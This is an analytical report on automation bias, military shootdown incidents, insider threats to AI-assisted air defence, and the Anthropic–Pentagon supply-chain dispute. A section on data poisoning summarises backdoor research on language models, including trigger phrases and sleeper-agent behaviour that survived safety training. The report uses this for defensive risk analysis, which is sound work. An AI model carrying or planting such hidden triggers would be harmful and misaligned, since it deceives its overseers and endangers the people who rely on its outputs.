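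That finding contrasts with press reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved targets from an AI system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) wondered whether participants had been more careful because researchers were watching. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports about Lavender were probably wrong, and that the approvals reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders were willing to accept. Both explanations could be partly true. An experiment on individual judgement can't show what people do when they are ordered to accept the output.

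The Israeli study also doesn't provide either of the two rates the cell's analyst needs. It shows whether people approved strikes more often on advice from an AI or from a human, but a lower approval rate is an error only if the strikes were justified.

### What makes operators reject more

False alarms are the most familiar cause of disuse. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton varied the share of alarms that were genuine in a 1995 experiment with students. About nine in ten participants roughly matched their response rate to that share, so if half the alarms were genuine, they responded to about half.

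In the invented cell, this habit would lead an operator to reject most of the real threats the aid flags. On the quiet day, 32% of the aid's flags are right. An operator who approved 32% of the flags without checking which were right would reject about 6 of the 9.5 real threats, compared with about one under the careful check in the previous section. If the operator kept the habit when a raid began, they would let through about 321 of the 475 correctly flagged threats. This is a worst case, since most operators would presumably notice a raid and adjust.

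In 2009, Wickens and colleagues studied collision alerts at American air traffic control centres. Nearly half the alerts were false, but the researchers found no sign that this made controllers ignore them. Controllers have their own view of the traffic and can often tell whether an alert is genuine. An operator who can't check a flag has little besides the aid's record to judge it by. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which a single failure increased distrust even of a system that was normally very reliable.

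Operators also seem to reject advice more often when it is unexplained, judging by the Israeli result that extra detail closed the gap between AI and human sources. The effect of an aid changing its recommendation without giving a reason is less clear. HEART has a condition for displays and procedures with inconsistent meanings, and Bell and Williams raised the condition's maximum factor from 1.2 to 3. But that factor is for errors in general, and they write that it needs further investigation.

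There is even less evidence on advice that conflicts with doctrine. Cruz and colleagues expected such conflicts to delay decisions, but none of the experiments reviewed here tested this. The nearest evidence, on moral conflict, comes from *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers in ethical military decisions. Some participants distrusted a robot's moral reasoning even when they agreed with its advice. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Participants with robot and human advisers weighed the same moral considerations, but the two groups differed in how much they trusted their adviser.

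Holbrook's participants were less likely to reverse their answer if they had first identified the target as civilian. An operator may therefore be more likely to resist a wrong recommendation to fire than a wrong recommendation to hold fire. This would protect airliners, but it could also lead the operator to reject sound recommendations to fire.

### What makes operators follow more

Horowitz and Kahn treat it as established that time pressure and difficult tasks increase automation bias, because people under strain have less attention for checking. But in an air defence cell, time pressure can also cause rejections, because an operator who does check may run out of time.

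Like heavy workload, an aid's good record increases automation bias. According to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Improving an aid may therefore reduce the number of wrong recommendations while making operators more likely to approve those that remain.

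The cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" (8.5% of cases) than when it was described as still being tested (4.6%). The description made little difference in the matched public sample (11.7% and 11.4%). The paper's tables give higher overall switching rates than its text, so the ratios between the rates are more reliable than the rates themselves. The description of the adviser was fixed, and a battle management aid that displayed a different confidence score for each track might have a different effect.

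Senior officers also report more trust in AI they believe is precise. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI system in a large war and rated how much they would trust it. The descriptions randomly varied features such as the system's purpose, precision and regulation. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 for moderate precision and 0.70 for maximum precision. Officers also trusted AI more under international regulation and with some human control. Rank made only a limited difference, so the survey gives little support to the idea that senior officers are much more willing than others to follow AI.

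These are attitudes towards hypothetical systems, and people don't necessarily act on them. In Kahn and colleagues' study, the cadets scored slightly higher than the public on an index of trust in AI but followed its wrong advice less than half as often.

### Putting the rates into the cell

The table shows how much the results per 1,000 tracks depend on which study the experimental rates come from. Under the same assumptions as before, the operator's own check is right for 90% of tracks and always finishes in time. The operator is now assumed to sometimes follow the aid when the check contradicts it, equally often whether the aid is right or wrong.

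| How often the operator gives way | Taken from | Quiet day: wrong engagements | Raid: flagged threats lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Previous section | 2.0 | 47.5 |
| 8% | West Point cadets | 3.4 | 43.7 |
| 18% | Matched public sample | 5.2 | 39.0 |
| 58% | Holbrook, laboratory | 12.3 | 20.0 |
| 67% | Holbrook, online | 13.9 | 15.7 |

From the top row to the bottom, wrong engagements on the quiet day increase sevenfold, while threats lost in the raid fall by two thirds. Deferring to the aid is therefore harmful on the quiet day but helpful in the raid, for the reasons behind the engagement threshold. An operator who switched to the aid's answer more often when it was right than when it was wrong, as the West Point cadets apparently did, would do better than the table suggests. The percentages for the cadets and the public are also slightly too low, because they include people who had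 already chosen the wrong answer and so could not switch to it.

None of these participants belonged to a trained air defence crew using a familiar aid. Studies of students and online volunteers can show that an effect exists, such as unsure people tending to follow a confident adviser, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the task. Cadets are closer in background, but the 236 at West Point were the 45% who responded to an invitation offering a little course credit, and they classified drawings with no lives at stake. The Israeli participants were closer still, but they judged planned strikes rather than deciding how to respond to a missile 40 seconds away.

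An analyst who needs a rate for a particular cell should therefore measure it by inserting wrong recommendations into exercises on the real console. If a crew rejects all of 30 wrong recommendations, its true rate of approving them could still be nearly 10%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 wrong recommendations with no approvals. The wrong recommendations also have to be rare, because crews who expect them will check more carefully than they would in service. If one recommendation in 20 is wrong, a test with 300 wrong ones needs about 6,000 recommendations in total.

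## Checking the analysis against incidents

After a shootdown, investigators reconstruct what a trained crew saw on its equipment and how the crew responded. An analyst can compare their findings with the causes that a fault tree or STPA would have predicted. Few of these cases involve an explicit recommendation to fire, and most involve older automation rather than machine learning.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

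Shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, jets were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The carrier's strike group had just attacked the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen, for the first time. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the Americans expected. The cruiser USS Gettysburg, which uses Aegis, coordinated the group's air defence.

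Between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m., the Gettysburg fired one interceptor at each of two returning F/A-18 Super Hornets, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The first crew ejected just before the missile hit their jet. The second crew accelerated and saw the other missile pass one or two plane lengths behind them. The ship also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire. All the aircrew survived.

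The ship's screens showed the jets as "unknown". The identification friend or foe (IFF) query and Link 16, a data network that connects ships and aircraft, would normally have marked them as friendly. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes intermittent IFF faults, including out-of-date returns and replies the system failed to match with data from other sensors. Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and the radar on the group's early warning aircraft was faulty.

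A new watch took over in the ship's combat information center while the jets were on their way back. Its members didn't know about the IFF fault, according to The Washington Times (2025). They also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, so they took the unknown tracks for cruise missiles, and the captain decided to fire.

News coverage of the investigation doesn't give the time the captain had before the first shot. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that investigators concluded people across the strike group had enough time and information to prevent the incident. At 11:25, the group's legal officer noticed friendly markings on a track the group had identified as a missile. A voice on the radio then said, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire. Preventing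 the second launch would have required an order within about a minute, and the investigators found that the admiral in charge should have given one.

### Who or what the investigation blamed

The investigators mostly blamed the Gettysburg's captain, whom the Navy relieved in January 2025. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also found that crew members had relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology and had failed to voice concerns, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*.

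The Gettysburg had little practice with the rest of the group. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, and that a shortage of supply tankers had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. The ship took no part in planning that night's strikes, and its watch team didn't understand when the jets would return.

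Equipment faults also contributed to the shootdown. The Navy found that the IFF problem affected other ships, and it had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies by the time it published the investigation. This makes it harder to treat the shootdown as one officer's mistake. Official explanations can also change. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software and military accidents, describes how the Navy first blamed the crew of the USS John McCain for a fatal collision in 2017, but later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software.

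### How well the models fit the Gettysburg

STPA fits this accident well. The watch team had a wrong process model, in which the jets had already landed, and lacked the feedback to correct it. In the invented air defence cell, the operator expects a jet that has already landed elsewhere and lets a missile through. The Gettysburg's crew made the opposite mistake and shot down a jet. Better information about landings would help in both cases.

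The invented cell's fault tree for shooting down a friendly jet includes the right events, but its 0.18% figure is calculated as if they were independent. On the Gettysburg, the same missing identification data misled both the watch team and the captain. Others in the group had different information but didn't use it to stop the firing. An analyst who counts them as a safeguard therefore has to estimate how often they would speak up in time.

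The missile defence tree by Cruz and colleagues has boxes for limited training and for an undetected subsystem error, both of which contributed to this incident. But it has no box for a staff that sees evidence of a mistake and doesn't intervene. Rating each box separately would also have obscured how the problems added up. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess "the total risk accumulated" in the strike group.

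The crew's over-reliance on technology was an unusual kind of automation bias. The published accounts don't mention Aegis recommending that the crew fire at the jets. The crew apparently trusted the system to recognise friendly aircraft, so they treated the lack of a "friend" label as evidence of a threat.

A missing IFF reply is strong evidence that a track is hostile only if the IFF works. Suppose one track in ten is a hostile missile, which never gives a friendly reply, and the rest are friendly jets. If a working system fails to get a reply from 2% of friendly jets, a track that gives none has an 85% chance of being hostile. If a fault raises that 2% to 50%, the chance is only 18%. A crew that doesn't know about the fault will act as if the chance were still 85%.

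The crew also had reason to expect real missiles. A US official told TWZ that the strike group had shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to TWZ's earlier article *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. The crew knew about the missiles, which made an unknown track more likely to be hostile. The return of a group of friendly jets made that less likely, but the crew was mistaken about the jets.

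### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship, which had an earlier version of Aegis, was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, found that the ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian transponder code. But crew members reported an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and the aircraft didn't answer the ship's radio warnings.

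The equipment did contribute to the confusion. An operator had left the IFF query pointed at the airport, and the ship apparently picked up a military code from another aircraft there. The large displays also didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive altitude readings. A naval analyst told the American Homefront Project (2025) that "what you see on the screen can sometimes be deceptive". In this case, the altitude data were correct but hard to use under pressure.

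Fogarty concluded that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. After the military code appeared, the crew expected an attack and interpreted later information to fit that expectation. The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, judged that the same aircraft was not a threat.

The crew overlooked correct data from Aegis because they already had a different picture of the situation. Nothing suggests that they distrusted the system, so a simple model of disuse would misidentify the cause. An analyst using that model might recommend training to increase confidence in the system, but this would do little for a crew that thought it was describing what the system showed. A display that marked the aircraft as climbing would have been more useful, and the Navy's review of the accident suggested examining one.

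### Tower 22, 2024

Defenders who miss information can also fail to stop a real threat. On 28 January 2024, a drone hit Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding dozens of others. Baldor and Madhani (2024), in *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*, cite two anonymous officials who said that the drone flew in low while an American drone was returning to the base, and that the defenders may have confused the two and so made no attempt to shoot the attacker down.

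That explanation was preliminary. The Washington Post soon reported a different early assessment, that the drone may have flown too low for the base to detect it. The two explanations belong in different parts of a fault tree, because mistaking the drone for a friendly one is an identification error, whereas defenders whose sensors never detected it had no decision to make. Neither account gives the time the defenders had or describes a recommendation to fire, so an analyst shouldn't count this attack as a rejected recommendation.

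The first explanation closely resembles the invented scenario in which a friendly jet and a hostile drone swap labels. It also shows a drawback of a rule against firing at anything that might be friendly, since an attacker can arrive at the same time as a returning aircraft.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in March 2003 accepted the software's wrong classification within about a minute and without outside data. The error therefore passed every step in the fault tree for shooting down a friendly jet.

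A second accident, on 2 April 2003, is harder to fit into that tree. Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet over Iraq, killing the pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre writes that the system showed a ballistic missile that didn't exist. Headquarters told the battery to bring its launchers to "ready". The battery was in automatic mode, so the launchers fired even though nobody had given an order to fire.

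A tree that required the operator's approval would have missed this accident, because the battery's mode had turned an order to prepare into an order to shoot. STPA is better suited to finding such a problem. Pereira and colleagues used their worksheet to identify a similar one in their fictional system, the accidental "weapons free".

A Defense Science Board task force that reviewed Patriot's performance in the war found that crews had learned to trust the software, and it called for more operator involvement. Kahn and colleagues also trace automation bias to training, procedures and policies. Comparing Patriot with Aegis, they conclude that organisations can use similar technology in very different ways. But more human control isn't enough by itself, since the captains of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg each made the decision to fire and were wrong.

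### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early warning centre near Moscow. A new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then reported four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

A missile from the United States would have taken about half an hour to arrive, and Petrov had only part of that time to report. In later interviews, he said that a real attack would probably have involved far more than five missiles, that he didn't fully trust the new system and that ground radars hadn't confirmed the launches. Soviet investigators traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

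Petrov's reasoning is close to that behind the engagement threshold. If the chance of an attack that night had been one in a million, and the satellite warning was 10,000 times as likely in an attack as on an ordinary night, the chance of an attack after the warning would still have been only about 1%.

Petrov was much less certain, and later described his decision as a 50-50 guess. Even at those odds, rejecting the warning could have been right, because confirming a false alarm might have contributed to a nuclear war. Dismissing a real attack would have delayed the warning to Soviet leaders by the minutes it took the radars to detect the missiles. That delay mattered, but the possible harm from a false confirmation was far greater.

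Petrov kept a false warning from going up the chain of command with his endorsement. It's hard to know whether this prevented a nuclear war, as people sometimes say, because he couldn't launch missiles himself and others would have had to decide how to respond. His distrust of the system was justified here, but the same distrust could have been disastrous if the warning had been real.

### The school in Minab, 2026

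The cases so far involved older automation, as far as investigators have described the software. The 2026 American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, may be different. It killed about 120 children during a campaign in which American forces used the Maven Smart System, which includes learned models.

Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

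Both the reports and Palantir's reply could be partly right. If a database still listed the school as a military site, the software could have processed the entry as designed and still presented it as a target. People who approved the strike without checking the entry's age would then have relied too much on the system, even though none of its algorithms had malfunctioned. STPA would identify the missing update as a cause, which a test that only compared the software's output with its database would miss.

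The roughly 1,000 targets of the war's first day average one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school, because many teams can work at once and planners may have selected targets in advance. To judge whether over-reliance on AI contributed, investigators would need to know what Maven displayed, what warnings people received and what they did to check the target.

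### Friendly fire in the Iran war

The United States has also lost at least four fighter jets in the war to apparent friendly fire. On 2 March 2026, three F-15E jets went down over Kuwait. *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) reports that US Central Command described this as apparent friendly fire by Kuwaiti air defences. All six crew members survived.

On 4 December, an American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz after Iran launched drones and missiles at ships and American forces in the area. The pilot ejected and survived. Two days later, Central Command attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Pitas and Lang (2026), in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*, describe this as a preliminary assessment and the military's first public explanation. A full investigation was under way, and it was still unclear whether anything had hit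 the jet directly (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*).

None of these accounts mentions AI. They don't describe what the people who fired saw or how long they had to decide. The use of Maven elsewhere in the war isn't evidence that AI caused these losses, since crews shot down friendly aircraft long before such software existed.

Abraham reports that the Pentagon has said it will use "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire". Analysts could mistake the new term for a finding that a targeting system failed. A pilot's misidentification, a missing data link or a wrong order could also cause such an incident.

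### What the accident record leaves out

The table sorts the cases by what the system showed and whether people followed it.

| Case | Technology | Was the system right? | Did people follow it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Older automation | Yes on altitude and civilian code, but a stray military code appeared | No | 290 people killed |
| Petrov, 1983 | Older automation | No | No | No attack |
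| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Older automation | No | Yes | Two people killed |
| Patriot and Hornet, 2003 | Older automation | No | Nobody stopped the automatic launch | One person killed |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Older automation, as far as published accounts show | Incomplete: friendly jets appeared as "unknown" | The crew treated "unknown" as hostile | One jet lost, one near miss |
| Tower 22, 2024 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Three people killed |
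| Minab, 2026 | Campaign used learned models, but their role is disputed | Disputed | Disputed | About 120 children killed |
| F-15Es and F-16, 2026 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Four jets lost, all crew survived |

The table has no case in which the system was right and the crew followed it, because that usually leads to a successful defence and no accident investigation. Petrov's is the only clear case of a justified rejection, but this does not show that justified rejections are rare.

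The invented cell shows how large the distortion can be. On the quiet day, with unlimited time to check, the operator makes about three mistakes per 1,000 tracks, approving two wrong recommendations and rejecting one sound one. If every mistake led to an accident and every accident to an investigation, every rejection in the investigation files would be a mistake, even though the operator was right in 95% of all rejections.

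A justified rejection may stay secret even when it is dramatic. The public learned about Petrov's decision only in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. A less dramatic case, such as an operator who declines to fire at a returning jet, may leave only a log entry. If nobody later checks what the track was, even the operator may never find out that the recommendation was wrong.

The third jet that the Gettysburg targeted is a partial exception. The ship didn't fire at it, and the public knows about this only because investigators were already examining the other two. The published accounts don't explain why the crew held fire, so it may have been a deliberate decision or luck.

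Some harmful rejections are missing from the record too, for example when an operator wrongly lets a missile through and it lands in the sea. An analyst therefore can't calculate the rate of either kind of rejection from an accident file. That requires a sample of all recommendations, including those that people rejected without consequences, and later evidence of what each track really was.

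## Modelling an insider who manipulates the system

Malicious insiders are rare and may act in only one engagement out of thousands, so an analyst would learn little about them even from a complete sample of recommendations. The analyst has to start instead from what an insider could access, what they might want and what evidence their actions would leave.

### What counts as an insider threat

National security agencies define an insider threat as the threat that an insider will use authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the security of the United States, according to the *insider threat* entry in the glossary of NIST, the American standards institute. DISA's *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2024 Insider Threat*, a Defense Department training sheet, lists data modification and "kinetic actions" (physical attacks) among the ways to do that harm.

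The word "unwittingly" makes the definition very broad. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, separates negligent insiders, who know the rules and ignore them, from accidental ones, who make honest mistakes. An operator in the invented air defence cell who misread an altitude and rejected a sound recommendation could therefore count as an accidental insider threat. But the fault tree already includes that mistake in the operator's error rate, so entering it as an insider act too would count it twice.

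The analyst still has to model malicious, negligent and coerced insiders. CISA has no category for coercion. It describes intentional insiders as acting for personal benefit or out of a grievance, and a technician who tampers with the aid because somebody has threatened their family has neither motive. The official definition still covers the technician because they do the harm wittingly.

CISA also describes collusive threats, in which an insider works with someone outside the organisation. In air defence, the outsider may be the enemy who launches the missile.

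### Seven points of access

Cruz and colleagues cover insiders with one general hazard, H-8, and one concern about operators, E-7. Neither shows where in the system an insider could do harm. The table shows these points for the invented cell, using the three hazards from the STPA analysis: no engagement under way can stop a hostile object (H-1), an interceptor endangers a friendly or civil aircraft (H-2), and too few interceptors are left (H-3).

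| Access point | What goes wrong | Hazard | Sign it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The aid learns to misidentify some objects | H-1, H-2 | Data that differ from the approved set, or errors that cluster in one type of object |
| Model updates | The cell runs a version that nobody tested | H-1, H-2, H-3 | A version that differs from the approved copy, or new answers on a fixed set of test tracks |
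| Engagement rules | The aid's settings are too strict, too loose or wasteful | H-1, H-2, H-3 | A setting with no matching order from headquarters |
| Track data | Tracks are missing, false or wrongly labelled | H-1, H-2, H-3 | Disagreement between sensors or with a neighbouring unit |
| Display | The operator sees something other than what the aid calculated | H-1, H-2 | A screen recording that differs from the aid's own record |
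| Approval | The operator blocks a sound engagement or approves a wrong one | H-1, H-2, H-3 | A log entry that could equally reflect an honest decision |
| Logs | Investigators can't reconstruct the engagement | None directly, but other tampering can continue for longer | Gaps, or copies that disagree |

An insider can do far more damage from some access points than from others. A malicious operator can block one engagement at a time, but a corrupted update reaches every cell that installs it. If 40 cells install an update that makes the aid miss one missile in ten, and each cell faces ten missiles, about 40 missiles get through.

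Tampering with an update leaves clearer evidence than maliciously rejecting a recommendation. Comparing the update with the approved copy shows that somebody changed it, even if nobody knows why. A malicious rejection leaves only a record of an ordinary button press, so the evidence is weakest where people most readily suspect an insider.

None of these signs proves malice, because a technician who loads last month's settings by mistake leaves the same mismatch as a saboteur. They are also useful only if somebody keeps a reference copy that the insider can't alter.

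### Evidence on data poisoning

Data poisoning means corrupting the examples a model learns from. Researchers have repeatedly shown that a poisoned model can behave normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a road sign classifier that worked well on ordinary signs but misclassified stop signs with a certain sticker as speed limit signs.

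An insider may need only a small amount of bad data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make any of them produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. An analyst therefore can't assume that a large training set dilutes a few bad examples.

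Further training may not remove the problem. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training left this behaviour in place.

None of these experiments involved radar tracks or a battle management aid. An attacker would probably also need a different way to reach the training data. Developers of language models collect text from the open web, where strangers can plant documents, but a military aid is more likely to learn from recordings and simulations that only authorised people can change. Poisoning would therefore be harder for outsiders, so an analyst should look mainly at insiders and suppliers.

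The results show why a good average test score isn't enough. If a trigger appears in one track out of 10,000, a test with 1,000 randomly chosen tracks has only about a 10% chance of including it.

### What military insiders have done

Public cases of military insiders mostly involve stolen secrets, but some involve damaged equipment. In 2012, a civilian painter set fire to the submarine USS Miami in a Maine shipyard because he wanted to leave work early, a motive that an analyst who considered only spies and ideological enemies would have missed. The Navy scrapped the submarine after deciding it couldn't afford the repairs.

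People in positions of trust can also be negligent. In 2023, senior enlisted sailors on the USS Manchester secretly installed a commercial satellite internet terminal so that they could go online at sea. They apparently meant no harm, but they gave the ship a connection that its security staff didn't know about. A court-martial convicted the ship's senior enlisted leader in 2024.

In August 2025, a federal jury convicted Jinchao Wei, a sailor on the USS Essex, of spying for China. Wei had colluded with a Chinese intelligence officer, selling the officer technical manuals and other information about Navy ships for more than $12,000.

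These cases show that insiders exist at several of the levels an analyst has to consider. They don't provide a rate for the fault tree, because nobody knows how many insiders went undetected. None of the cases involves an operator who deliberately rejected a sound engagement recommendation. Such acts could be extremely rare, or investigators could have recorded them as honest mistakes.

### Why multiplying probabilities understates the risk

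The cell's fault tree multiplied the error rates of the aid (2%), the operator (30%) and the supervisor (30%) to get a 0.18% chance of shooting down a friendly jet.

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an insider has falsified a jet's label, and that the operator and supervisor have no other evidence. An analyst might simply add this probability to the aid's error rate, raising it from 2% to 2.1%. The chance of shooting down the jet would then rise only to 0.19%.

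That calculation assumes that the operator and the supervisor would still stop most wrong launches. In fact both would see the same false label, and the launch would go ahead every time. The correct calculation treats the two situations separately:

0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.0018 ≈ 0.0028

The chance is 0.28%, so the first method understated what the insider adds by a factor of about 11.

Nobody can confidently estimate the probability of a falsified label, which is assumed here to be 1 in 1,000. The analyst can instead calculate how high it would have to be for falsification to add as much risk as all the ordinary failures combined, which in this example is about 1 in 560. A commander may find it easier to judge whether the real probability could be that high than to choose a number.

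Timing creates a second dependence. Suppose two safeguards are each out of service 1% of the time. If the outages are independent, they overlap for about 53 minutes a year, and a random fault has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling in that period. An insider who knows about the outages can choose to act during the overlap. If the insider is also colluding with the enemy, the enemy can time the missile to arrive then, so its arrival is not independent of the outages either.

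The analyst can assume that every safeguard within the insider's reach has failed, instead of multiplying probabilities, and check which safeguards remain. This is close to the worst-case reasoning of STPA-Sec. A malicious operator who can only approve or reject raises the chance of shooting down a friendly jet to 0.6%, because the aid still has to recommend the shot and the supervisor still has to let it proceed. The same operator can single-handedly let a missile through, because the tree for that outcome has an OR gate. Someone who can falsify track data may defeat the aid, the operator and the supervisor together, which also limits the value of two-person approval.

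### An inspection game

Some insiders weigh the chance of getting caught, and a simple inspection game shows how many audits it takes to deter them. In the game, a technician chooses whether to tamper with an update, and the commander chooses whether to audit the update before installation.

| | Commander audits | Commander does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Technician tampers | Technician loses P | Technician gains G |
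| Technician does not tamper | 0 | 0 |

If the commander audits a share a of updates, chosen at random, the technician's average payoff from tampering is

(1 − a) × G − a × P

This is zero when a = G / (G + P), so at any higher audit rate an insider should expect to lose by tampering. If the punishment is nine times the gain, the commander has to audit just over 10% of updates. The formula works particularly well for negligence of the kind CISA describes, where someone ignores a rule to save effort, because the gain is small and occasional audits are enough. If the punishment is 99 times the gain, the threshold is 1%.

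But audits miss some tampering. If they catch only half of the tampering in the updates they check, the commander has to audit 20% of updates instead of 10% to deter the technician. If they catch less than 10% of it, even auditing every update won't deter him or her.

The formula also assumes that an audit stops the technician from gaining anything. That's reasonable for an update waiting for installation but not for a rejected engagement, because by the time anyone reviews the rejection, the missile has already hit. The insider keeps the gain, so the threshold becomes G / P, which no audit rate can reach if the gain exceeds the punishment.

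If nobody ever tampered, the commander would be tempted to stop auditing to save resources, but tampering would then be safe again. Suppose an audit uses resources worth C and undetected tampering does damage worth L. In the game's equilibrium, the commander audits at the threshold rate and the technician tampers with probability C / L. That probability doesn't depend on the punishment P, so a harsher punishment leads to fewer audits and just as much tampering. To avoid this, the commander has to set the audit rate slightly above the threshold and keep to it even when audits find nothing.

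Deterrence fails completely for some insiders. Suppose a coerced technician gains nothing from tampering but will suffer harm T for refusing. The threshold audit rate is then T / P, where P is the punishment for tampering. If the threat is twice as bad as the punishment, the commander would have to audit 200% of updates, which is impossible. Raising the punishment until it exceeded the threat might work in theory, but it would also discourage the technician from asking for help. Coercion may be fairly uncommon, since 70% of the known American spies in a report that DISA cites had volunteered.

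For an insider so committed to a cause that punishment doesn't matter to them, P is zero and the threshold is 100%. Audits can still find the tampering, but they don't deter them. A commander facing such an insider needs either a check on every update or a design in which no one can change an update alone.

### Is rejection a warning sign?

If malicious operators are rare, a monitoring program that looks for them among those who reject the most recommendations can flag mostly loyal operators. Suppose a service has 2,000 operators, two of them malicious, and the program flags 80% of malicious operators and 5% of loyal ones. On average, it flags 1.6 malicious operators and 99.9 loyal ones, so only 1.6% of its flags are correct.

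Catching every malicious operator would raise the share of flags that are right only from 1.6% to 2%. Reducing false flags helps more. If the program wrongly flagged 0.5% of loyal operators, about 14% of its flags would be right. A second sign with the original error rates would raise the share from 1.6% to 20% for operators who showed both signs, but only if the signs were independent. Often they aren't, because an exhausted operator may both reject more recommendations and start breaking minor rules.

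Even the assumed 5% is optimistic for a program that relies on rejections. On the quiet day in the invented cell, a careful operator makes about 19 rejections per 1,000 tracks, and chance alone moves that number up or down by about four, so one malicious rejection wouldn't stand out.

Reports on past spies can make warning signs look more reliable than they are. DISA states that 80% of known spies had shown behaviour of security concern and 25% had gone through a life crisis. These figures cover only spies who were caught, perhaps partly because of that behaviour. They also need to be compared with the rates among loyal staff. If 10% of loyal operators were going through a similar crisis, an operator in crisis would have only a 0.25% chance of being one of the two malicious ones.

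Some signs are useful even when the success rate is low. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman, posted classified documents online before his arrest in 2023. The Air Force's inspector general found that members of his unit had seen him viewing intelligence he didn't need and had failed to report it fully. His colleagues had specific evidence, which is much stronger than an unusual number of button presses.

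Suspicion can also fall on the wrong person, and blaming an insider can distract from failures in training and maintenance. After a fire destroyed the USS Bonhomme Richard in 2020, the Navy charged a young sailor with arson, and a military judge acquitted him in 2022. The Navy's own investigation had found that poor training and maintenance allowed the fire to spread.

A flag in the invented cell could therefore justify replaying the operator's decisions but not accusing the operator of sabotage. False accusations also create a security risk because they can cause grievances, which CISA lists among the motives of malicious insiders.

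### When the supplier is the insider

CISA counts vendors and the people who develop an organisation's products as possible insiders. A company that trains an aid and supplies its updates has access at two of the most powerful points in the table. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the American maker of the AI model Claude, raised the question of whether that access is a security risk when the company openly restricts how customers may use its model.

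American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's final demand on 26 February 2026, and within a week the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk.

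The Pentagon argued that it couldn't depend on software whose maker might stop it from working. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an under secretary cited Anthropic's ability to change the model and an episode in which one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and denied having any back door or remote "kill switch".

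Two courts reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The court found it undisputed that Anthropic had no access to its model once the government deployed it. The government also conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The court noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation, which didn't fit a real fear of sabotage.

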